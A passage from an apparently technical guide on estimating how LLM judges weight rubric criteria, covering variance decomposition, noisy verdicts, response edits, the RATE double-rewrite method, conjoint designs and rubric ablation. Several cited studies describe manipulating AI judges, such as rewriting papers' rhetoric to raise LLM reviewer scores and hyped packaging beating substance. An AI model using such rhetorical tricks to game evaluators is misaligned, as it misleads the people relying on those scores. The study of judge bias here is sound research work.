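Another family of methods divides R², the explained variance, among the criteria. Correctness explains 0.608 of the variance if it enters the regression first, but adds only 0.068 if it enters after reasoning. Reasoning explains 0.548 if it enters first, but adds only 0.008 after correctness. The remaining 0.540 of explained variance is credited to whichever criterion enters first. This dependence on order also affected the weights in Cooksey, Freebody and Wyatt-Smith's study of teachers.

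The Shapley share, named after a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages over all possible orders:

- correctness: (0.608 + 0.068)/2 = 0.338
- reasoning: (0.548 + 0.008)/2 = 0.278

The shares add up to 0.616, the R² of the full regression. Statisticians also call this method LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in 1980. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traced how researchers in several fields had reinvented it. In one version, dominance analysis, the analyst first checks whether one criterion adds more to R² than another regardless of which other criteria are already in the regression. If it does, it clearly ranks higher. If neither criterion always adds more, their average contributions, which equal the Shapley shares, can still rank them, but the ranking depends on the averaging.

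For pairwise choices, a researcher can use logistic regression. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) extends the same averaging to it by replacing R² with another measure of fit. The number of regressions doubles with each added criterion. Ten criteria require 1,024 regressions, which are easy to run, but running all the regressions for 87 criteria would be impossible.

Johnson's relative weights are a much faster alternative. The method replaces the criteria with uncorrelated variables that resemble them as closely as possible, regresses the score on these, and then assigns the explained variance back to the original criteria. *The Johnson relative weight*, a guide from the French research agency CEA, describes the results as estimates of Shapley values for linear models. With two criteria, the relative weights exactly equal the Shapley values, so they are again 0.338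 and 0.278.

*Determining Predictor Importance In Multiple Regression Under Varied Correlational And Distributional Conditions* (Whittaker, Fouladi and Williams, 2002) reports simulations in which dominance analysis and Johnson's method identified the most important predictor more often than the commonly used measures did. This supports using the two methods to rank criteria, but finding the top criterion is easier than estimating how much more it counts than the next.

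Shares need confidence intervals just as coefficients do. Grömping's free package relaimpo, described in *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R*, calculates them by resampling the data. In Grömping's simulations, such intervals sometimes missed the true share up to twice as often as they should have. Testing whether a share is zero also takes extra care because shares can't be negative, so even an irrelevant criterion gets a small positive share in almost any sample. *Determining the Statistical Significance of Relative Weights* describes a resampling procedure for this test.

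### Credit by association

Shapley shares have a serious drawback as weights, because they credit a criterion for being correlated with an influential one. Suppose the judge ignored reasoning and gave correctness a weight of 0.78. At the same correlation of 0.9, reasoning would still get a share of 0.246, about 40% of the explained variance.

*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) considers the extreme case, in which several predictors are perfectly correlated and only one has any effect. The Shapley method divides the credit equally among them, so the one that matters gets very little when there are many. The paper argues that no method should be able to measure the importance of one such predictor, and that an infinitely wide confidence interval would be appropriate. For ordinary regression problems, it prefers measures based on leaving one predictor out. In the two-criterion example,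 the simplest of these gives 0.068 for correctness and 0.008 for reasoning.

A variant by Barry Feldman also averages over the orders, but weights them so that a criterion with a coefficient of zero gets a share of zero. It would give correctness a share of 0.554 and reasoning a share of 0.062. Grömping found that when the criteria were positively correlated, the variant's estimates varied more between samples than ordinary Shapley shares did.

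Grömping defends the ordinary shares by arguing that a criterion with a zero coefficient can still influence the score. Good organisation might raise a judge's score only by making a response easier to follow. If the regression also included a verdict on how easy the response was to follow, the coefficient for organisation would be zero, even though better organisation still raised the score. The regression would look the same if organisation had no effect and merely tended to occur in responses that are easy to follow. The ordinary shares spread credit across both criteria to reflect uncertainty about which explanation is true.

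The measures answer different questions:

| Measure | Correctness | Reasoning | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.60 | 0.20 | change in the score when one criterion rises and the other stays the same |
| Loss from leaving one out | 0.068 | 0.008 | variance that only this criterion can explain |
| Shapley share or Johnson's relative weight | 0.338 | 0.278 | average contribution to R² over all orders |
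| Feldman's variant | 0.554 | 0.062 | the same, with no credit for a zero coefficient |
| Group coefficient | 0.80 together | 0.80 together | change in the score when both criteria rise |

The coefficient is closest to what most people mean by a judge's weight, though it is hard to estimate. A Shapley share measures how much of the variation in one set of scores is attributed to a criterion. Calling that share a weight would wrongly suggest that this judge gives correctness and reasoning almost equal importance.

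### Noise in the item verdicts

So far the example has assumed perfect item verdicts. As noted earlier, random errors in verdicts can shift weight between related criteria, and at a correlation of 0.9 the shift can be large. Suppose the verdicts on correctness have a reliability of 0.80 while the verdicts on reasoning are perfect. The regression then gives

- correctness: 0.26 (true weight 0.60)
- reasoning: 0.51 (true weight 0.20)

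The order of the weights has reversed. The weight on reasoning now includes some of the effect of correctness that the noisy verdicts failed to measure. R² falls only from 0.616 to 0.577, so the error is hard to detect from the fit. More responses don't help, because they only make the wrong estimates more precise. The sum of the weights is much more stable, falling from 0.80 to 0.77.

If both sets of verdicts have a reliability of 0.80, the coefficients are 0.41 and 0.30. Their order is right again, but their ratio is less than 1.4 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

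A reliability of 0.80 is realistic, but reliability can differ a lot between criteria. On HelpSteer-2, a set of rated responses, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* found reliabilities of 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity but only 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. A regression on verdicts like these would tend to underestimate the weight of coherence and attribute some of its influence to the other criteria.

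Averaging repeated verdicts only partly corrects the weights. With four runs and independent errors, the reliability of the correctness verdicts rises from 0.80 to 0.94, and the coefficients improve to 0.45 and 0.33. The researcher can instead correct for the noise by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the verdicts before solving for the weights. With the exact reliability, this recovers the true weights of 0.6 and 0.2. But if the researcher assumes a reliability of 0.85 when it is actually 0.80, the corrected weights are again only 0.45 and 0.33. It is therefore best to repeat the correction over a range of plausible reliabilities.

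When a judge's errors are mostly false positives, they shrink the coefficients of rarely met criteria the most. The judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* accepted 10.4% of checklist items that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. In a regression on verdicts with these error rates, a criterion's coefficient shrinks by about 10% if half the responses meet it and by two-thirds if only 5% do, assuming that the criteria are uncorrelated and the overall score depends on what the response really contains. The shrinkage is larger for the rarer criterion because most of the responses marked as meeting it do not.

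### Criteria that almost every response meets

The variance formulas given earlier imply that a criterion nearly every response meets gets a small variance share, however much it affects the score. Compare a safety criterion and a clarity criterion that are uncorrelated, each contributing its squared weight times p(1 − p):

- safety, worth 5 points and met 99% of the time: 25 × 0.0099 = 0.248
- clarity, worth 1 point and met half the time: 1 × 0.25 = 0.250

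The two criteria account for the same amount of variance, although failing on safety lowers the score five times as much as failing on the other. This is an example of range restriction, in which a criterion varies too little in the sample to reveal its influence.

The raw coefficient for safety is still 5, but the sample may contain almost no evidence about it. Two hundred responses would include two unsafe ones on average, and there is a 13% chance that they would include none, in which case no regression could estimate the weight.

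Cao and colleagues' study shows the effect on real judges. Harmfulness had the largest average weight of the 87 attributes, at 5.4 times the average size, compared with 3.9 times for the correctness of the final answer. But the judges consistently found one response more harmful in only 13% of comparisons, and one more correct in 35%. Squaring the weights and multiplying by these percentages gives a rough measure of variance, ignoring correlations between attributes. On this measure, correctness ranks above harmfulness, at 5.4 to 3.6. The weight is more useful for understanding what a judge does with a harmful response, while the variance measure is the better guide to what usually separates the responses in this set.

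### When to report a single weight

A researcher can report a separate weight for a criterion if its effect can be distinguished from those of its closest correlates. To test this, the researcher estimates the difference between its weight and theirs, with a confidence interval, and checks that the conclusion holds under plausible corrections for noise in the verdicts. Both outcomes of a yes/no criterion also need to occur often enough that a few unusual responses don't determine the result. The researcher should report the number of responses in the rarer category alongside the weight.

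If the criterion fails this test, the researcher should report only a weight for the group, name the criteria in it, and state that the data do not show how the weight divides among them. With 200 responses, the difference between the weights of correctness and reasoning has an interval of about 0.02 to 0.78, so the difference barely passes when the verdicts are perfect. If the reliability for correctness is 0.80, the apparent order of the two weights reverses, so the researcher can defend only a combined weight of about 0.8. If a decision depends on how that weight divides, the researcher needs responses that do well on one of the two criteria and poorly on the other, and may have to create them by editing.

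## Changing the response one criterion at a time

A regression compares different responses, so it can attribute to a criterion the effect of anything correlated with it. Comparing each response with a version edited to change only one criterion avoids this problem. Such an edit is called a response perturbation. If the edits make responses clearer and change nothing else, the average change in the overall score is the effect of clarity.

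A feature can predict a judge's behaviour well and still have no effect on it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined why two Gemma judges gave different scores to the same texts. Length and stylistic features predicted the gap better than any other feature the researchers observed. The researchers then edited the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps. One edit shortened each text, to a median of 69% of its length, while keeping every technical claim and number. Another removed hedging and emphasis without changing the length. The edits changed the gap by only 0.02 and 0.04 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals ruled out effects much larger than 0.2. Length and style were presumably correlated with some other property of the texts that affected the gap.

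### From an edit to a weight

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a criterion and a direction, such as making clear answers unclear.
2. Write an edited version of each response.
3. Collect item verdicts on both versions, and check that the target criterion moved and the others did not.
4. Have the holistic judge score both versions in separate calls, with its usual prompt.
5. Average the differences in the overall score.
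6. Divide by the average change in the target's item verdict.

The last step is to divide the change in the overall score by the change in the item verdict, so that edits of different sizes can be compared. Suppose item verdicts run from 1 to 5. Inserting a serious error lowers the correctness verdict by 3 points and the overall score by 2.4. Shuffling the paragraphs lowers the clarity verdict by 1 point and the overall score by 0.8. Both edits lower the overall score by 0.8 per verdict point, so correctness and clarity appear equally important, even though the first edit lowered the score three times as much. The division assumes that the score changes in proportion to the verdict. A researcher can test this by making the same edit at several strengths. The edits in *BabelJudge* (2026) have a severity setting, which controls, for instance, what fraction of an answer's sentences to delete.

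Language models usually write the edits, and they need strict rules. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editor must leave everything but the target criterion alone, including awkward phrasing, and may declare an edit infeasible. A second model judges each rewrite. If the rewrite fails, a third model corrects it once, and the researchers discard it if it fails again. Discarding bad edits is sensible, but it limits the results to responses that are easy to edit.

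The check in step 3 is worth doing with a different model from the editor, because the editor may overlook its own mistakes. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) had Llama 3 score original and edited transcripts on qualities such as confidence and sentiment, and flag any invented figures. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three unrelated model families to write, check and judge the edits, and human annotators decided whether each edit ought to change the verdict.

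When a judge doesn't react to an edit, it is hard to interpret the result without checking that the edit worked. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the rubric fixed and edited each response to reverse whether it met the relevant criterion, so the judge should have reversed its verdict every time. It did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The judge may have been insensitive, but some of the edits may also have failed to reverse anything.

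Any rewording can change a judge's verdict, so the researcher also needs a control edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. When they applied this standard to an earlier benchmark of clinical models, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant.

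Those percentages count changes in any direction. An average change in score is less affected by random reactions, because increases and decreases cancel out. But if paraphrasing tends to improve responses, that improvement doesn't cancel out, and the researcher should subtract it from the effect of the targeted edit.

Editing also needs fewer responses than comparing unrelated ones, because whatever the two versions share cancels when their scores are subtracted. In the earlier noise-ceiling example, single scores had a noise variance of 0.8, and the real variance between responses was 2.4. If the effect is the same for every response, 100 edited pairs estimate it with a standard error of √(2 × 0.8/100), or about 0.13. Comparing 100 responses that meet the criterion with 100 unrelated ones that don't gives a standard error of √(2 × 3.2/100), or about 0.25.

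When criteria interact, adding a quality and removing it can change scores by different amounts on average. The judge in the eight-score example gives 3 points for completeness if the answer is correct and 1 if it is wrong. Suppose 80% of the complete answers are correct, but 20% of the incomplete ones are. Making the complete answers incomplete lowers their scores by an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 points, while completing the incomplete ones raises theirs by an average of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 points. The 1.4-point average is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to add missing material.

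### Varying several criteria independently

A factorial design includes every combination of several criteria. The eight-score table is an example, with one response for each combination of correct, complete and clear. Each criterion is met equally often whether or not the others are, so the criteria are uncorrelated and the regression can easily separate their effects. The design also shows interactions, which single edits reveal only if the researcher compares their effects on different kinds of response.

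Political scientists and economists use random samples of such combinations in conjoint experiments, where people choose between profiles of, say, job applicants. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, give the formal definition of the usual measure, the average marginal component effect. For a yes/no criterion it is

average of (score if met − score if not met), over all combinations of the other criteria

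In the eight-score example, this gives completeness an effect of 2, the same as its regression coefficient. Molitor and colleagues show that the two are equal whenever the attributes vary independently, even if the judge doesn't add them up. But both depend on how common each combination of attributes is.

Ten yes/no criteria give 1,024 versions of every response, too many to manage, so researchers usually score a random sample of combinations. If they keep adding to the sample until the results look clear, repeatedly checking ordinary confidence intervals produces too many false positives. Molitor and colleagues provide wider intervals that remain valid however often they are checked. In their tests, using these intervals to decide when to stop often cut the planned sample by more than 25%.

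Comparing a criterion's effects on two judges' scores can be misleading when the criterion has several levels, because each effect is relative to a reference level. Suppose judge A gives average scores of 8, 7 and 5 to applicants with exact, close and distant skills, and judge B gives 7, 7 and 5. A distant match lowers the average score by 3 points with A and 2 with B relative to an exact match, although both judges give distant matches an average of 5. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people, therefore mainly reports the average outcome at each level, known as a marginal mean.

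### The weights of a hiring judge

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) ran a full factorial experiment on an LLM judge. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers from typical values on Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they work. The profiles varied in skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform, work preferences, past employers, education and first name. They matched every profile with 16 project descriptions, making 172,800 pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 three times per pair, and they averaged the ratings.

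The regression compared each profile with an ideal candidate who matched the project in every respect.

| Departure from the ideal candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distant skills | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Wants remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Closely related skills | −0.3 |
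| Part-time preference | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic-sounding name | less than 0.01 (not significant) |

The weighted sum explained 90% of the variance. The three ratings differed for only 2.48% of pairs, so the noise ceiling must be close to 100%, and nearly all of the unexplained 10% is repeatable. A random forest, which can capture interactions, reached 93% on the data used to fit it. Some interactions involved the candidate's name. For example, inexperience lowered the scores of candidates with Arabic-sounding names by 0.07 points less than it lowered others' scores, while a lack of reputation lowered them by 0.07 points more.

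A fit of 90% is much higher than the 7% to 70% that linear regressions achieved on Arena-Hard-Auto, but the tasks are hardly comparable. The hiring judge read short, structured profiles, and the researchers knew the exact value of every attribute. With chatbot answers, the item verdicts are uncertain.

The ranking of attributes depends on which values the researchers chose. Inexperienced candidates had one year of experience when the project required at least five. A candidate with four years might have lost far less than 2.25 points, and experience could then have ranked below reputation. The researchers also gave the model no rubric and asked only for a probability of hiring, so the results reflect its default weights rather than how it applies stated criteria.

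It is also unclear how far the weights generalise beyond one model, now old, and one prompt in French. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked the model to rank three candidates instead of scoring them one at a time, skills became by far the most important attribute, and names and education gained influence. In a version with copywriters, the fit was still 86.5%, but skills mattered much more and candidates with female names scored significantly lower.

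### Why rewrites change more than one thing

Hoffmann and colleagues could change "1 year" to "5 years" and leave the rest of a profile identical, but most criteria in a writing rubric have no such field to change. Adding material to make an answer more complete also makes it longer and can make it less clear. A language model that rewrites the answer also tends to make other changes, such as correcting typos or tidying the format.

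A model told to change only one attribute can still change others. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives this instruction by requesting an improvement that is "significant but isolated" to one attribute. *VoirDire* reuses a set of GPT-4 rewrites meant to add only formatting or references to answers, and notes that the rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answers. Item verdicts will reveal some of these changes, but only on the criteria the researcher thought to check.

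### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, correct for unwanted changes without having to list them. Their method, first released in 2024, compares two rewrites with each other instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. Suppose a response is clear. A model rewrites it to be unclear, then rewrites the unclear version to be clear again. The estimated effect of clarity is

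score of the second rewrite − score of the first rewrite

For a response that starts out unclear, the rewriter makes it clear, then rewrites that clear version to be unclear. The researcher subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's. If the rewriter always corrects typos, both rewrites have correct spelling, so spelling doesn't affect the difference.

The algebra shows what the method assumes. Let e₁ be the average accidental change in score from rewriting a response to meet the criterion, and e₀ the average accidental change from rewriting it not to. For a response that meets the criterion, the two estimates are:

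- one rewrite: true effect − e₀
- two rewrites: true effect + e₁ − e₀

Suppose the true effect of clarity is 1.0, and any rewrite also adds 0.6 points through polish, whether it makes the response clearer or less clear. Comparing an original with its rewrite gives an estimated effect of 0.4 if the original was clear and 1.6 if it was unclear. Comparing two rewrites gives 1.0 in both cases because the polish cancels out.

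Averaging the 0.4 and the 1.6 would also give 1.0, but this works only if the sample is balanced and both kinds of response gain equally from the polish. Reber and colleagues built a test in which the gains were unequal. They measured how starting a film review with a vowel affects its score from a reward model, which is trained to score the quality of text. The true effect should be about zero. They added typos only to reviews that already started with a vowel, and used GPT-4o, which tends to fix typos, as the rewriter.

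One of these reviews scored −7.6 originally, −5.6 after the first rewrite and −5.6 after the second. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of reviews that start with vowels and consonants both became more biased as the researchers added more typos. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The method is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

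RATE requires the accidental changes to be the same, on average, in both directions. Suppose the true effect of clarity is 1.0, and rewriting adds 0.6 points of polish when it makes a response clear but only 0.1 when it makes one unclear. Comparing the two rewrites then gives 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. This is a problem for completeness, because adding material lengthens a response and removing it shortens it. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't cancel these opposite changes, so the estimate includes any direct effect of length.

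The method also assumes that the accidental changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the response meets the criterion. This assumption can fail when the judge uses a scale from 1 to 10. If a clear response already has a 10, polish can't raise its score, but it can still raise the score of the unclear version.

For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a plain comparison of responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. They did not test prompted LLM judges, but the same calculation applies to any judge that returns a score.

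### Editing in both directions

Later studies have used opposite edits to separate the effect of a criterion from the effect of being rewritten. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models rewrite each of 120 machine-learning papers in opposite directions on six aspects of rhetoric. Five LLM reviewers then scored the results. The table gives the average changes and two figures calculated from them.

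| Aspect | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favorable evidence | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.592 | −0.007 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.540 | −0.083 |
| Breadth of claims | +0.136 | −0.289 | 0.425 | −0.077 |
| Prominence of contributions | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.143 | +0.121 |

The difference measures the effect of the aspect itself, and the average roughly measures the effect of rewriting in either direction. For the prominence of contributions, both versions scored higher than the original. Anyone who tested only the stronger version would have attributed its 0.192 gain to prominence, though much of that gain seems to come from the rewriting.

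The results also depended on the rewriter. Under the standard review prompt, the difference for evidence was 0.630 when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and 0.298 when GPT-5.5 did. The reviewers were the same, so Opus probably made larger edits. A researcher who doesn't divide the difference by the size of the edit could mistake the effect of larger edits for a larger criterion weight.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses opposite edits to test explanations of a reward model's choices. One language model explains a choice by proposing a behaviour that the reward model might favour. Another adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the lower score rises and the higher score falls, which guards against a rewriter that improves every response. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35% to 38% of the time.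 After training on the results of these tests, smaller models' explanations passed 38% to 48% of the time, so most plausible explanations still failed.

A statistical alternative is to keep imperfect texts and adjust for their other features. But those features partly encode the criterion under study, so an ordinary adjustment is biased. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the bias by residualising the features, that is, removing the part that overlaps with the criterion.

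### When correlations and edits disagree

In an influential early study, *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) obtained very different results from correlations and from edits. They added criteria to the judging prompt of Arena-Hard-Auto, the benchmark that Feuer's later regression study also used, and correlated the scores on each criterion with the overall scores, averaging over four judges. They then damaged one model's answers in several ways and measured how much its benchmark score fell.

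| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Edit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |
| Correctness | 0.881 | one important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | compressed as much as possible | 63% |

Conciseness seems almost irrelevant from its correlation, yet compressing the answers was very costly. Correctness seems important, yet errors cost little.

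The difference in judges is unlikely to be the reason. Feuer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the edited answers to save money, but it was also one of the four judges used for the correlations, and the correlation for conciseness varied little between judges (standard deviation 0.128).

Averaging explains more of the difference, because each correlation compares the average scores of whole models rather than the scores of single answers. Better models tend to do better on correctness, completeness and style together. The judge also gave all its verdicts at once, so its verdict on one criterion may have influenced the others (a halo effect). The 0.881 correlation for correctness is therefore poor evidence that correctness has a large weight, and it is consistent with errors lowering the score only slightly.

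Averages also don't show how the judge would score unusual answers, such as sarcastic or extremely compressed ones, because chatbots seldom write them. Suppose a judge scores medium-length answers higher than rambling or extremely terse ones. If typical answers fall on both sides of the length it scores highest, conciseness may have no correlation with the overall score, even though extreme compression would sharply lower the score.

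Compression probably also removed more than wordiness. The editing model had instructions not to remove factual claims, but an answer can lose examples, explanations and formatting while keeping all its claims. Completeness, which had a correlation of 0.963 with the overall score, would then fall along with length. The 63% therefore reflects the effect of everything that changed. A follow-up experiment could isolate conciseness by removing only repetition and using item verdicts to check that completeness had not changed.

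The edits were also unequal in size. One wrong fact leaves most of an answer intact, while sarcasm affects every sentence. If the error lowered the correctness verdict by half a point and sarcasm lowered the style verdict by 3 points, the losses per point would be 26% and 32%, nearly the same. These verdict changes are invented, but they show that the raw comparison of 13% with 96% is weak evidence about the weights.

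Measuring the loss as a percentage of the win rate has the opposite effect, understating how much sarcasm matters relative to an error. If the model originally won half its comparisons, the 13% loss for an error would reduce its win rate to 43.5%, and the 96% loss for sarcasm would reduce it to 2%. On the log-odds scale of logistic regression, those are drops of 0.26 and 3.89, so sarcasm would count 15 times as much as an error, not seven times.

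Extreme edits and lost content could together plausibly explain the conciseness result. The small penalty for errors is more troubling, because the researchers chose an important fact in each answer and changed it by hand. GPT-4o-mini may have detected the errors but given them little weight, or it may have missed them.

### Style and substance in research ideas

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and produced 15 variants of each, including a plain version and a paraphrase as controls. Some variants changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information. A few combined weak substance with impressive style.

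Human annotators found that about 93% of a sample of style edits preserved the scientific substance. The figure fell to 87.5% for the most heavily hyped variant, so a few of the apparent style effects may come from changes in substance.

The study uses three measures. The style shift is the average absolute difference between the scores of a restyled idea and of its paraphrase, so a judge that ignored style would score close to 0. Substance recognition is how often the judge gives a higher score to the stronger of two versions. The adversarial win rate is how often a plain, strong version scores higher than a weak one with persuasive packaging. These are the results when the judges had no background literature:

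| Judge | Style shift | Substance recognition | Adversarial win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 2% | 1% |

Averaged over these judges and two further settings that supplied literature, the style shift was 0.566, substance recognition was 50.4% and the adversarial win rate was 55.4%. Ji and colleagues conclude that direct LLM judges are sensitive to style and weak at recognising substance. These averages overstate the problem for most of the judges. Ties count as failures, so a score of 50% doesn't mean a judge was guessing, and Llama-3.1-8B, an old, small model, failed almost completely. Without it, substance recognition would average 62% and the adversarial win rate 70%.

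A small style shift can also be misleading. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to review papers, had a shift of only 0.078 when it received a fixed set of papers as background. But its substance recognition was zero, because it had stopped distinguishing between ideas. Style affected the clarity dimension most, and clarity is partly a matter of style, so some of the shift may be legitimate.

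None of these numbers is a weight. The style shift is measured in points, while the other two are percentages of pairs. Comparing the weights of style and substance would require the average score change from each kind of edit, divided by the size of the edit.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* makes a similar distinction for a single criterion, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Seven judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. They were 12 percentage points more likely to change their verdict when an edit broadened a claim (such as from "this basin" to "all basins") than when it made the claim more emphatic. A single weight for overclaiming would hide this difference.

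### Noticing a difference and acting on it

A judge that doesn't lower its score for an error may have missed the error or given it little weight. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) separated these possibilities using 500 invented scenarios in which two sources disagree and one has a better record of accuracy. They asked the model in one call which source had been more reliable, and in another which account it supported. They then swapped the sources' records and measured how much more often the model supported an account when its source had the better record.

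| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All five models could identify the better source almost perfectly, but the effect of source quality on their choices ranged from nothing to complete reversal. GPT-5.4 responded much more to whether reports were independent, which changed its choices by 70 points. GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to independence. The scenarios don't involve grading responses, so these figures are not judge weights, but the same design would work for a judge.

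An inserted error could lower a judge's overall score by 0.8 points on average for either of two reasons. The judge may penalise errors heavily but often miss them, or it may notice every error and penalise it lightly. The researcher can distinguish these cases by asking the judge, in a separate call, whether each version is correct. In the first case, the verdict might change for only 40% of the edits, with the overall score falling by 2 points for those and staying the same for the rest. In the second, the verdict changes every time and the score always falls by 0.8. Dividing the average fall in score by the fraction of edits that change the judge's own verdict gives a weight of 2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Dividing instead by the fraction that change the verdict of another model, one that notices every error, gives 0.8 in both cases, because this weight combines how often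 the judge notices errors with how heavily it penalises them.

The separate call asks directly about correctness, which encourages the judge to look for errors, so it may find some that it would overlook while reading a whole rubric.

A judge that misses errors needs to be replaced with a more capable one or given a reference answer, but instructions may be able to change a low weight. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models without adding new evidence. In the two 27-billion-parameter models, restating the facts made the source's record more influential. Adding a principle about how to weigh evidence increased the record's influence by 39 and 47 percentage points, compared with presenting the same evidence as structured records. The 9-billion-parameter model showed no comparable change.

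## Changing the rubric by deleting, reversing or weighting criteria

Editing responses shows which qualities affect a judge's score, whether or not the rubric mentions them. People who write rubrics also need to know how much the scores depend on the rubric. The usual test is criterion ablation, which means removing one criterion from the rubric and rescoring the same responses.

### Deleting one criterion

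A basic ablation has five steps:

1. Score the responses with the full rubric, using the prompt and settings that the judge will have in practice.
2. Delete one criterion, leave everything else alone, and score the responses again in fresh calls.
3. Restore the criterion, reword or reorder the rubric without changing its meaning, and score the responses once more.
4. Compare the scores and rankings from step 2 with those from step 1.
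5. Subtract the change that the rewording caused.

The average score can hide the effect of a deletion. Suppose a judge gives clear answers 1 point more than unclear ones under the full rubric. Deleting the clarity criterion lowers the scores of clear answers by 0.2 points on average and raises those of unclear ones by 0.2. If half the answers are clear, the average score stays the same, but the advantage of clear answers falls from 1 point to 0.6. It is therefore better to fit the regression under both rubrics and compare the clarity coefficients.

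The difference of 0.4 is the effect of naming clarity in the rubric. The other 0.6 is the weight the judge gives clarity even when the rubric doesn't mention it. An ablation effect near zero can therefore mean that the judge ignores a criterion, or that it rewards the quality just as much when the criterion is deleted. The coefficient under the shortened rubric shows which is true.

Naming a criterion matters most when the judge would otherwise neglect it. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) had judges grade reports on security problems in simulated cloud systems. Without a rubric, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every correct report and every report that missed an important problem. When the researchers gave it six hand-written checks as a single paragraph, to be read as a whole, it passed 97.9% of the correct reports and failed all the flawed ones.

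### How much change to expect from rewording

Some scores will change even if the deleted criterion had no effect, because a judge doesn't always give the same score when a prompt is repeated. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the score scale, so that 1 instead of 5 meant excellent, and kept the criteria the same. After they converted the scores back, Gemma-4-31B had given the same score as before to 80.8% of a set of summaries, and GPT-5.4 to 81.9%. When they repeated the original prompt without reversing the scale, Gemma gave the same score 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. The reversal therefore added about 17 percentage points of disagreement for Gemma and 4 for GPT-5.4.

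An ablation needs a stricter control than rerunning the same prompt, because deleting a criterion also shortens the prompt and moves the later criteria up the list. Rewording alone can have a large effect. *JudgeSense* (2026) cites Yagubyan's finding that switching between prompts with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats a reordered rubric as a new measuring instrument.

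It is better to compare a deletion with several rewordings than with one, because rewordings differ in how many scores they change. If deleting a criterion changes 30% of the scores and five rewordings change between 18% and 26%, with an average of 22%, the deletion changed 8 percentage points more than the average rewording but only 4 more than the most disruptive one. The same check applies to coefficients. A fall from 1 to 0.6 is convincing if the coefficient stays between 0.9 and 1.1 across rewordings, but not if it ranges from 0.5 to 1.3.

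Few one-at-a-time ablations of a holistic judge's criteria seem to have been published. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) reports one. The judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, was given five criteria and decided whether an AI customer-service agent had completed its task. Deleting the criterion on fulfilling the user's request lowered the judge's accuracy from 77.4% to 75.8%, and no other deletion clearly made it worse.

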